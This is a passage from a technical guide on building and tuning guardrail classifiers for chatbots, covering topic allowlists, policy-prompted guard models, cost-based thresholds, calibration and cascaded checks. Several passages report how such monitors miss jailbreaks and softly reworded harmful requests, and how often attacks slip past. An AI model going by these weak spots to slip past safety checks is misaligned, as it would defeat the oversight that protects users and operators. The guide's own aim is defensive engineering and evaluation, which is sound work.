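| "Your adviser called me a stupid old cow… How do I make a complaint?" | 0.88 | Blocked |
| "Your adviser said something insulting… How do I make a complaint?" | 0.07 | Passed |
| "You stupid old cow. How do I make a complaint?" | 0.91 | Blocked |

The classifier's score depends mostly on the insult and very little on who said it to whom. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would let the complaint through, but it would also pass any direct insult that scored 0.89. The gap of 0.03 is too small for a threshold to separate the two reliably.

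Better training data could widen the gap. The annotation guidelines should exclude reports of abuse from the definition of abuse, as Bazaid and Zubiaga's do for women's accounts of mistreatment. The training examples should include the same insults both quoted and aimed at someone. With a guard model, the client could add a sentence to the policy exempting abuse that a user quotes or reports, then rerun all three messages to see whether it has any effect.

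The ministry could also stop blocking messages for insults alone and send those with high toxicity scores to a member of staff, who would see that this one is a complaint. The output check needs testing on the same case, because a strict classifier may block a reply such as "I'm sorry our adviser called you a stupid old cow." The simplest fix is to instruct the chatbot to acknowledge an insult without repeating it.

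## How is a classifier fitted to one client's own rules?

Two clients can want opposite labels for the same message. If a user asks, "How many 200 mg ibuprofen tablets can I take in a day?", a pharmacy's chatbot should answer and a bank's chatbot should decline. Any classifier that gives the message one fixed label will be wrong for one client.

The words in a message can also be misleading. Here are some verdicts the two clients might want:

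| Message | Pharmacy's chatbot | Bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "How many 200 mg ibuprofen tablets can I take in a day?" | Answer | Decline |
| "My card was declined when I paid for my prescription." | Refer to staff | Answer |
| "I've taken twice my usual dose. What should I do?" | Say where to get urgent help | Say where to get urgent help |

The message about the declined card is on topic for the bank, even though it mentions a prescription. If someone may have taken an overdose, replying "I can only help with banking" is dangerous.

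### From a written rule to a decision

The bank could turn its wishes into a working rule in four steps:

1. List the permitted kinds of request, such as questions about accounts, cards, payments and loans. This list is an allowlist.
2. List the forbidden kinds, such as requests for medical advice or investment tips. This is a blocklist.
3. Settle the borderline cases. For example: "If a message mentions a medicine but asks about a payment, permit it."
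4. Run the classifier on messages that staff have labelled, and reword the rule where its verdicts are wrong.

A policy-prompted classifier is a language model that receives the written rule along with each message. OpenAI trained two open-weight models for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 120b. Its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words like "usually", and tells clients to state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 works best.

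Testing should show whether the classifier applies the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image classifiers, pairs each image with two policies that require opposite verdicts and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A supplier that serves both the pharmacy and the bank could pair the ibuprofen question with each client's policy in the same way. A classifier that ignored the policy would get half of the individual verdicts right but none of the pairs.

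### Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber writes rules for the policy-prompted classifier it uses to keep its customer-facing chatbots within their purposes. Each chatbot has four lists: permitted user requests, forbidden user requests, permitted answers and forbidden answers. The entries describe kinds of request in ordinary language, so nobody has to collect example messages for each chatbot.

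A language model drafts the allowlist from the chatbot's code, system prompt, product requirements and available tools. The classifier then runs in shadow mode on live traffic, and the engineers add legitimate types of request that the draft left out. The blocklist starts with known attacks, such as prompt injection, and types of off-topic request. Clients that would rather answer or redirect off-topic requests can leave those types out. The engineers also look for overlap between the two lists, because a request that matches both gives the classifier conflicting instructions.

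The classifier is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. In Uber's tests, it approved 99–100% of legitimate messages, while a 3-billion-parameter model approved only 49–67%. However, it let through 15% of attacks. An 8-billion-parameter model let through 7%, but it blocked more legitimate messages.

The classifier reads a long policy with every message, but about 93% of the input is the same each time, so the system can reuse most of the computation. The model also saves time by outputting only one token, "allow" or "block". On a single processor, the median check took 19–25 milliseconds, not counting network delays.

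### The PAGE benchmark

To test the design, Pal and colleagues created PAGE, a set of 2,180 labelled user requests and assistant answers for four imaginary assistants, one each for office documents and email, Slack messages, banking, and travel. Some messages came from an existing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote others, and templates generated most of the attacks. The researchers made the most useful off-topic examples by taking 288 messages that were legitimate for one assistant and giving them to another. As with the ibuprofen question, nothing in their wording marks them as unacceptable.

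PAGE has 1,004 acceptable messages and 996 that the classifier should block, not counting 180 that mix acceptable and unacceptable requests. About half of the 996 are attacks and half are off-topic. The researchers gave the same model five different sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Correct blocks, of 996 | False positives, of 1,004 | Recall | False positive rate | Recall on off-topic messages |
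|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 747 | 37 | 75.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 897 | 37 | 90.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Revised allowlist | 949 | 36 | 95.3% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist | 508 | 87 | 51.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 976 | 82 | 98.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Replacing the general description with the revised allowlist alone adds 202 correct blocks and removes one false positive. Adding the blocklist as well produces only 27 more correct blocks, along with 46 more false positives. Together, the two lists add 229 correct blocks and 45 false positives compared with the general description.

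The trade-off looks worse in ordinary traffic, where most messages are acceptable. If 10% of messages should be blocked and these rates held, the revised allowlist would correctly block about 95 of every 1,000 messages and wrongly block about 32. Using both lists would catch about three more unacceptable messages and wrongly block about 40 more acceptable ones. A client whose chatbot can move money might accept that, but a client trying to block requests for limericks shouldn't.

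Pal and colleagues conclude that an allowlist is necessary and sufficient, but their test cannot support a conclusion that strong. Their blocklist mostly described attacks, so it was unlikely to catch an off-topic travel request. They also based PAGE's labels on the same allowlists they gave the classifier, which favours allowlists over any other way of stating the rule. A blocklist that named the off-topic subjects users actually raise would probably do better than 14.5%.

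The researchers revised the first allowlist after looking at its mistakes, tightening entries that were too broad and clarifying others. Because the revision drew on messages from the PAGE benchmark, they also split PAGE into separate parts and tested each version on a part that had not informed it. With two parts, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. However, attacks built from the same template could appear in both parts, so new attacks may be harder to classify.

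Results also varied by assistant. With the revised allowlist, the false positive rate was 0.8% for travel and 6.4% for banking, and recall on off-topic messages was lowest for Slack, at 85.6%. Uber reports that in production, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are wrongly blocked and fewer than 2% of unacceptable ones get through, but it does not give the counts behind these rates.

The classifier blocked 92.2% of the mixed messages, so someone who asks the banking assistant for a balance and a poem would usually get neither. Whether that is correct depends on the client. Pal and colleagues' accuracy figure is 95.6% if mixed messages should be blocked and 88.6% if they shouldn't.

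### Rules with exceptions

Real policies contain exceptions, such as the bank's permission to discuss a payment for medicine. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies. It pairs each of 1,000 generated conversations with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest has about 16 rules that can be judged separately. The next adds exceptions and conditional requirements, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the hardest expresses a similar structure in invented terminology. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a model named exactly the rules that had been broken.

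| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

This test is much harder than deciding whether to block a message, because the average conversation broke about six rules and a model that missed one got no credit, even though it would still have blocked the conversation. Still, the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a strong reason not to give a guard model a long policy full of exceptions.

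Judging one rule at a time almost eliminated that drop. However, someone has to decide beforehand which exceptions belong with which rule, and each rule needs a separate call. That may be practical for a bank with five rules. *AdaGuard* instead uses one model to give a separate verdict on each policy in a list.

Zhang and colleagues traced many errors to surface cues. Models matched a keyword regardless of who said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it, as in the earlier example of a complaint that quotes abuse. The models also applied exceptions when one phrase resembled the exception's condition but the context ruled it out.

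*PL-Guard* (2026) handles exceptions with formal logic. Its developers convert the policy in advance into a fixed set of conditions and logical rules. For each message and answer, the system estimates which conditions hold and then applies the rules. The bank's exception could become:

block if (asks for advice about a medicine) and not (asks about a payment)

A model still has to evaluate each condition, but it no longer has to combine them. Writing the exception this way also reveals a gap in the rule, which allows a whole message through if it asks about both a payment and a dose.

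### Training on debated examples

A client may prefer to train a small classifier on its rule, but it seldom has enough labelled messages. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, generate the training data from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. GovTech's generated data covered many system prompts, whereas BARRED produces difficult examples for a single rule. One of the rules in their tests forbids a chatbot to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees. The process has four steps:

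1. GPT-5-mini lists ways in which relevant conversations can differ. One possibility is that the coordinates belong to a landmark and not to a person.
2. The program picks one of these variations and a label at random. GPT-5-mini then writes a borderline example that is supposed to fit both, and explains why the label is right.
3. An "advocate" model defends the label, whatever its merits, before two "judge" models. One judge is inclined to find violations and the other applies the rule strictly. The example enters the training set only if both accept the label within two rounds.
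4. If they don't, GPT-5-mini rewrites the example in response to their objections and the debate starts again. The program discards an example that keeps failing.

In one case, GPT-5-mini was asked to write a conversation that obeyed the GPS rule, but the chatbot in its draft gave out the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges objected, and in the rewritten version the chatbot refused to locate the technicians and gave the coordinates of two service centres. Without the debate, the classifier would have learned from the draft that disclosing an employee's location is acceptable.

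Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned several models on them. The other tasks were detecting repeated user messages, checking whether an AI assistant's plan followed its instructions, and recognising health advice. These are the accuracies on test examples labelled or written by people:

| Model | Repetition | GPS privacy | Plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
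| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, prompted | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, prompted | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

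Fine-tuning greatly improved the small models. GPT-4.1-nano's scores on two tasks rose from little better than guessing to over 0.9. But the paper's claim that its fine-tuned models consistently beat all the alternatives is too strong. Prompted GPT-5-mini came within 0.02 of the best fine-tuned model on three tasks. On the repetition test, a gap of that size is about three examples out of 158. GPT-5-mini also beat the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks and tied with it on a third.

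Health advice is the exception: the best fine-tuned model led GPT-5-mini by 0.16, although GPT-5-mini had written and judged all of the fine-tuned model's training data. GPT-4.1 reached 0.85 with a prompt alone, so GPT-5-mini may simply have distinguished information from advice differently than the human annotators did. A few borderline examples in its prompt might have narrowed the gap.

The debate seems worthwhile. In one comparison, accuracy on human-labelled examples was 0.85 with the debate, 0.58 with training on unchecked examples, and 0.53 when a single model was asked to criticise and improve its own examples.

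Still, GPT-5-mini plays both judges in the debate, so their agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. If the model's interpretation of "health advice" differs from the client's, both judges can agree on the wrong label and the classifier will learn it. The client should therefore label a sample of the accepted examples itself before training. It should also test the classifier on real messages, because the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano did better on generated test examples than on human ones in three of the four tasks.

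None of the four tasks was topic relevance. A rule about GPS coordinates has a limited number of borderline cases, but a bank's users can bring up any unrelated subject, so 1,000 examples might leave many subjects uncovered.

### What existing tools let a client configure

Commercial and open-source tools differ most in how they handle subjects the client hasn't listed. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models, lets a client deny up to 30 topics. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, each topic has a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five sample phrases. Clients must not define a topic by exclusion, as in "All contents except medical information", and AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* lists "DENY" as the only valid type. A bank can therefore block the ibuprofen question by denying medical advice, but it can't set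 the filter to block everything except banking, so a request for a limerick will pass unless a denied topic covers it.

Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, has a filter that accepts a list of valid topics and a list of invalid ones. According to Drupal's *Restrict to Topic Guardrail*, a language model identifies which of the listed topics appear in a message. The filter blocks the message if any invalid topic appears, or if the client has supplied a valid list and no topic on it appears.

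These rules treat mixed requests inconsistently. With the documentation's sample settings for a shop, a question about shipping and stock tips would be blocked because stock tips are on the invalid list, but a request for shipping information and a poem would pass because shipping is valid and poems are on neither list. Changing Drupal's similarity threshold wouldn't help, since it only sets how closely the topic names the model returns must match those on the lists.

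LangWatch's *Off Topic Evaluator* uses an allowlist of topics with short descriptions. Its default list includes small talk, so greetings like "Hello" don't need a special rule.

NVIDIA's topic-control model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on generated conversations, takes instructions in prose. NVIDIA describes its input as the client's instructions plus the conversation so far. If the instructions assign the chatbot a role, such as banking assistant, everything outside that role is off-topic by default, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*. The client can also block subjects within the role, such as cryptocurrency.

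Rules written in prose can restrict the kind of answer as well as the subject, which a list of topic names could hardly do. In an example from NVIDIA, the instructions limit a chatbot to public information about a company. When a user asks it to speculate about how a recession would affect the business, the classifier returns "off-topic", even though the question is about the company.

A client needs its own labelled messages to find out how well its settings work, whatever tool it uses. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates precision, recall and F1 from a file of these messages and can compare several models. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because guard models' scores vary widely between kinds of risk, as *GuardSet-X* (2025) found in a test of 19 models.

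### Prompting, training or correcting

Writing the rule into a prompt is the quickest way to start, but accuracy suffers when the policy is complicated. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, when given several policies at once, labelled a text correctly under all of them only 46.3% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning did so 43.2% of the time.

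According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Few clients have that many. BARRED's 1,000 generated examples are a cheap substitute, but its results give little reason to expect better accuracy than a good prompted model's. The stronger reason to train a classifier is to get similar accuracy from a much smaller model, which matters when traffic is heavy and the rule rarely changes. Pal and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned classifier at Uber, but it did worse on chatbots absent from its training data and after a chatbot's rules changed.

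Correcting an existing classifier makes sense when its mistakes are mostly of one kind. If the classifier is prompted, the client can reword the rule, as Uber did when it revised its allowlists. If it is a hosted service or a trained model that the client can't easily change, the client can add a second check. For example, the bank could send every blocked message that mentions a card or payment to a policy-prompted model, which could overrule the block so that the customer with the declined card gets an answer.

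A second check on blocked messages can't catch false negatives, because the system has already let those through. OpenAI's own moderation instead starts with small, fast classifiers that have high recall. They select texts that might break a rule, and a slower model applies the written policy to those texts. The small classifiers can produce many false positives, since the slower model can clear them, but any violation they miss never reaches the slower model.

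For a new chatbot, the bank would do best to start with a short prompted allowlist and have staff label the messages it misclassifies. Those labels would show whether rewording the allowlist is enough. If the bank later needs a smaller or faster model, it could train one on these real borderline cases, which neither GovTech nor Mazza and Levi had at the start.

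## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

A classifier fitted to a client's rules produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the system blocks a message. A good choice depends on how much each kind of error harms the client, whether the scores can be read as probabilities, and what proportion of real messages are unacceptable. A test set with equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable messages doesn't reflect that proportion.

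### Precision at live prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of off-topic messages, R the classifier's recall and F its false positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are off-topic, and the system blocks R × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are in-domain, and it wrongly blocks F × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing correct blocks by all blocks gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a supplier advertises 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. This is what a client would see in 10,000 messages:

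| Share of messages that are off-topic | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 5% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

If one message in a hundred to the health ministry's chatbot is off-topic, half of the messages it refuses are legitimate.

When off-topic messages are rare, reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching the last few off-topic messages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of attacks when attacks make up 0.1% of interactions. Cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. Since clients rarely know the exact prevalence, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values.

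The value of F in the formula depends on which acceptable messages the test included. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that one detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when all the acceptable cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were hard. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set seven safety classifiers to flag 1% of one collection of ordinary chatbot messages. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of a different collection. A client should therefore measure F on its own users' messages before using the formula.

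### What each error costs

Suppose that a score p really is the probability that a message is unacceptable. Blocking the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and passing it is a mistake with probability p. If a false positive costs C_FP and a false negative costs C_FN, blocking is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With costs of 1 and 4, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the system should block a message with a score of 0.25 even though the message is probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule and compares such a decision to refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

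The client should set the costs, because it and its users bear them. Engineers can estimate what an unwanted limerick costs in computation, but the ministry's caseworkers know better what happens to someone who gives up on a claim. The ratio can differ greatly between checks, as in this table of invented costs:

| Check | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
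| Off-topic message | 4 (a claimant gets no answer) | 1 (the chatbot writes a limerick) | 0.80 |
| Abusive message from a user | 3 (an angry claimant gets no help) | 1 (the chatbot answers an insult politely) | 0.75 |
| Toxic answer from the chatbot | 1 (the system writes another answer) | 19 (the ministry's chatbot insults a citizen) | 0.05 |

The cost rule also shows how far to raise the threshold when the chatbot itself refuses most off-topic requests. GPT-5 refuses about 98% of plain off-topic questions, so one that the classifier missed would be answered only about one time in 50. The cost in the first row would fall from 1 to 0.02, and the threshold would rise from 0.80 to 0.995.

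The same arithmetic can show that a classifier isn't worth using. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 1,400 texts from seven public collections. To compare them, Hu calculated an average cost per message, in which M is the share of harmful texts a model misses and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive:

cost = (1 − π)F + πλM

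OLMo-2 7B wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless texts and missed 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5 32B wrongly flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. The table applies the formula to both models at 5% prevalence and adds the option of blocking nothing.

| | Misses cost the same as false positives | Misses cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Block nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |

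If the two errors are equally harmful, the client would do better with no classifier than with either model at its default threshold. A higher threshold might make one of the models worth using.

Clients that can't agree on how to weigh false positives against false negatives can cap the false positive rate, as Karne did, or use a supplier's presets. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a model that scores risk from 0 to 100 and suggests thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. It can also choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a small labelled set, but F1 ignores how the client weighs the two kinds of error, and the best threshold for F1 changes with the prevalence in that set. A client that has labelled a random sample of its own traffic can add up the weighted errors at each possible threshold and pick the threshold with the lowest total. This works even if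 the scores are not true probabilities.

### Checking whether scores are probabilities

The cost rule needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are unacceptable. To check this, an engineer sorts labelled texts into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its texts that are unacceptable. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and the points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal.

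Most studies of guard models plot confidence instead, meaning the probability that the model gives to whichever label it chose. A text with a toxicity score of 0.1 is labelled safe with a confidence of 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N texts, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts:

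| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Labelled correctly | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 56% | 0.002 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.97 | 90% | 0.056 |

The ECE is 0.073, or 7.3%. This classifier is overconfident, since it is right less often than its confidence implies.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1% of messages are off-topic, a classifier that scores every message 0.01 has an ECE of zero but can't separate the off-topic messages from the rest. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide large errors on one kind of text. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1 8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, most of which it confidently flagged.

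Temperature scaling is the usual repair for overconfidence. It divides a model's raw scores by a number T before converting them to a probability:

score = e^(z_yes/T) / (e^(z_yes/T) + e^(z_no/T))

In the earlier ShieldGemma example, raw scores of 2.0 and 0.5 gave a score of 0.82. With T = 3, they give 0.62. The engineer picks the T that best fits a set of labelled texts kept out of training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method the simplest and fastest of those it compared, and often the most effective.

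Temperature scaling can change a classifier's decisions at any threshold other than 0.5, although papers commonly say that it doesn't change them. For example, raw scores of 0 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No" give "Yes" a probability of 0.12 before scaling and 0.34 after scaling with T = 3. A system that blocks messages above a threshold of 0.2 would therefore pass this message before scaling and block it afterwards.

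### How well calibrated are guard models?

The main study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), tested nine open guard models on 12 public benchmarks and calculated expected calibration error (ECE) using 15 bins. Six could classify users' prompts, and all nine could classify chatbots' responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

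High accuracy did not guarantee calibration. On prompts that included jailbreaks, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% with an ECE of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues then tried to recalibrate the scores without retraining the models. When they chose T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, average ECE on prompts barely changed. Llama Guard's fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled texts. It gives the model a blank input, treats any leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and corrects for it.

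Contextual calibration had modest results on prompts, although the paper calls it "impressively effective" for them. It lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) by only 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for five of the six models and raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it raised MD-Judge's average ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Choosing T on labelled examples from the same collection as the test prompts helped more. With just 100 such examples, Llama Guard's ECE on that collection fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 20.5% to 16.4%.

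Later results suggest that the choice of examples matters. Hu fitted T on half of a pool of texts and tested it on the other half, which cut the ECE of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so these models were very overconfident before scaling. In *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), every public guard model tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as a log of an AI agent's actions. The researchers trained their own model to be less confident about a case if it did badly on other versions of it. Its ECE on unfamiliar inputs averaged 7.9%, compared with 18.5% with temperature scaling.

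Scores bunched near 0 and 1, like those of the reasoning model in Na's tests, can also make verdicts unstable. Karne had to set the threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard within 0.00000001 of 1 to get a false positive rate of 1%, and 17–25% of its verdicts changed between runs.

### Correcting scores for live prevalence

Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable texts, as Rzepka and colleagues did with 86 questions of each kind. Even scores perfectly calibrated on balanced data are too high for live traffic in which off-topic messages are rare.

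On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means that off-topic messages get this score nine times as often as in-domain ones. For example, 9% of off-topic messages and 1% of in-domain messages might get it. If 5% of live traffic is off-topic, 10,000 messages include 500 off-topic ones, of which 45 get this score, and 9,500 in-domain ones, of which 95 do. A message with this score therefore has a probability of 45 / 140, or about 0.32, of being off-topic.

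The general correction uses odds, p / (1 − p):

live odds = development odds × [π_live / (1 − π_live)] / [π_dev / (1 − π_dev)]

For the score of 0.9, the odds are 9 × (0.05 / 0.95) / 1 ≈ 0.47, which correspond to the same probability of 0.32.

A client can correct the threshold once instead of correcting every score. In this example, a threshold of 0.2 on live probabilities corresponds to 0.83 on the uncorrected scores. Applying 0.2 to the uncorrected scores would block messages with only about a 1% chance of being off-topic.

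The correction assumes that only the prevalence of off-topic messages has changed, so the off-topic messages in live traffic must still resemble those in the development data, and so must the in-domain ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls a change in prevalence alone "prior probability shift" and distinguishes it from changes in the texts themselves. The assumption is doubtful for a classifier trained on messages written by GPT-4o, because real users write differently and adjusting for prevalence can't correct for that difference.

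The scores must also first be calibrated on the development data, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out. If an engineer calibrates on a random sample of live traffic instead, the scores already reflect live prevalence, and correcting them again would make them too low.

To estimate live prevalence, staff can label a random sample of messages. A rough alternative is to work back from the share of messages that the classifier flags, f. Since f = πR + (1 − π)F,

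π = (f − F) / (R − F)

If a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 5.9% of live messages, the estimated prevalence of messages it should flag is (0.059 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 5%. This estimate is wrong if either rate has changed since the classifier was tested.

### How errors add up

A legitimate message has to pass every classifier. If two classifiers each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, a legitimate message passes both with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the system wrongly blocks about 2% of legitimate messages.

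The risk of blocking a legitimate message grows over a conversation. If a classifier has a 1% false positive rate, the chance that it blocks at least one of ten legitimate messages is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. With two such classifiers, the chance is 18.2%. To interrupt no more than 2% of ten-message conversations, each of the two would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

The two classifiers' errors are not independent when the same thing misleads both. The word "overdose" in a legitimate question, for example, might raise both its off-topic and toxicity scores. If two classifiers each blocked 1% of legitimate messages and always made the same mistakes, together they would still block only 1%. Karne's results were closer to independence. When any two of the seven classifiers ran together, each with a 1% false positive rate, they flagged 1.5–1.9% of 10,000 ordinary messages. A client should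 therefore plan on a combined false positive rate of about the sum of the two rates.

False positives also cluster within conversations. Someone asking about treatment for an overdose may use the word "overdose" in every message. This clustering means fewer than 9.6% of conversations would be interrupted, but some users would get almost no answers. Measuring the rate per conversation directly is better. When Mishra and colleagues ran their small neural network on about 1,000 ordinary conversations, it flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on which version of their generated data they had used to set the threshold.

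Two classifiers that look for the same harm can miss the same messages. Karne tested this on 344 harmful requests that a chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Karne adjusted each of the 21 possible pairs of classifiers to a combined false positive rate of 1%. In 15 of the pairs, both classifiers missed the same request more often than they would have if their misses were independent. At the classifiers' original thresholds, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. When the better classifier of that pair was used alone, with its threshold lowered to give the same false positive rate, it missed 116, so adding the second classifier helped little.

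### Sending uncertain messages to a second check

A system can use two thresholds instead of one. It passes messages that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower model or a person for a second check.

The cost rule extends to this design. Suppose the second check costs C_R and is always right. It is worth using when C_R is less than the expected cost of passing the message, p × C_FN, and also less than that of blocking it, (1 − p) × C_FP. That gives a band of scores:

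C_R / C_FN < p < 1 − C_R / C_FP

If the two errors carry losses of 1 and 4 and a second check adds a loss of 0.2, the band for a second check runs from 0.05 to 0.80. If the check adds 0.5, the band shrinks to 0.125–0.50. Above 0.8, the band disappears, and the single threshold of 0.2 gives a lower expected loss for every message.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated such costs for human review of content moderation. They calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. They then trained a small model to predict when a language model's verdict was wrong. With GPT-4o mini on about 900 test items, they report that using this model led to an expected cost of $38 and 148 reviews, compared with $132 and 331 reviews for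 the best simple measure of confidence.

The $38 figure is misleading because the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for each error that reviewers miss and also subtracts the same amount for each error they catch. Elkan warned against measuring costs from different baselines in this way. Counting each benefit once gives a cost of roughly $125, about the same as the $127 for never using a reviewer. The new method chose items for review much better than the simple measure did, but a human review cost 64% as much as an error, which was too expensive to save much.

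Confident mistakes fall outside the band of uncertain scores. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a lightweight word-based classifier to screen for jailbreaks and sent uncertain cases to a larger model. The lightweight classifier handled 80% of messages from familiar sources on its own, with high accuracy. But it passed 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources with high confidence, so the larger model never received them. Widening the band would not catch these errors unless it covered nearly everything.

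A band helps more when the classifier is less confident in its wrong verdicts. In Hu's test, removing the least confident half of the verdicts cut the error rate from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2 9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo. Temperature scaling can't improve this because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

When errors are expensive, it may be better to use the stronger model for every message. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that one large model generally beat a small model backed by a large one once an error cost more than $0.10, ignoring the extra delay.

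For borderline topics, the chatbot can also ask the user a question, such as "Is this about a claim you've made?" A legitimate user can answer in a few seconds and avoid a refusal. However, someone trying to misuse the chatbot can just answer yes, and the question makes little sense as a response to an insult. A slower model suits output checks, since the user is already waiting for an answer. A person is too slow for most live chats but can handle abusive complaints if the chatbot tells the user when to expect a reply.

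## How are these classifiers benchmarked?

A client needs to know a classifier's error rates to set a threshold. Most published error rates come from a few public test sets, which are collections of texts with labels that researchers treat as correct. The best-known sets test for harmful text. No test set for topic relevance is as well established, though OffTopicEval and PAGE, both described earlier, come closest.

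### The main public test sets

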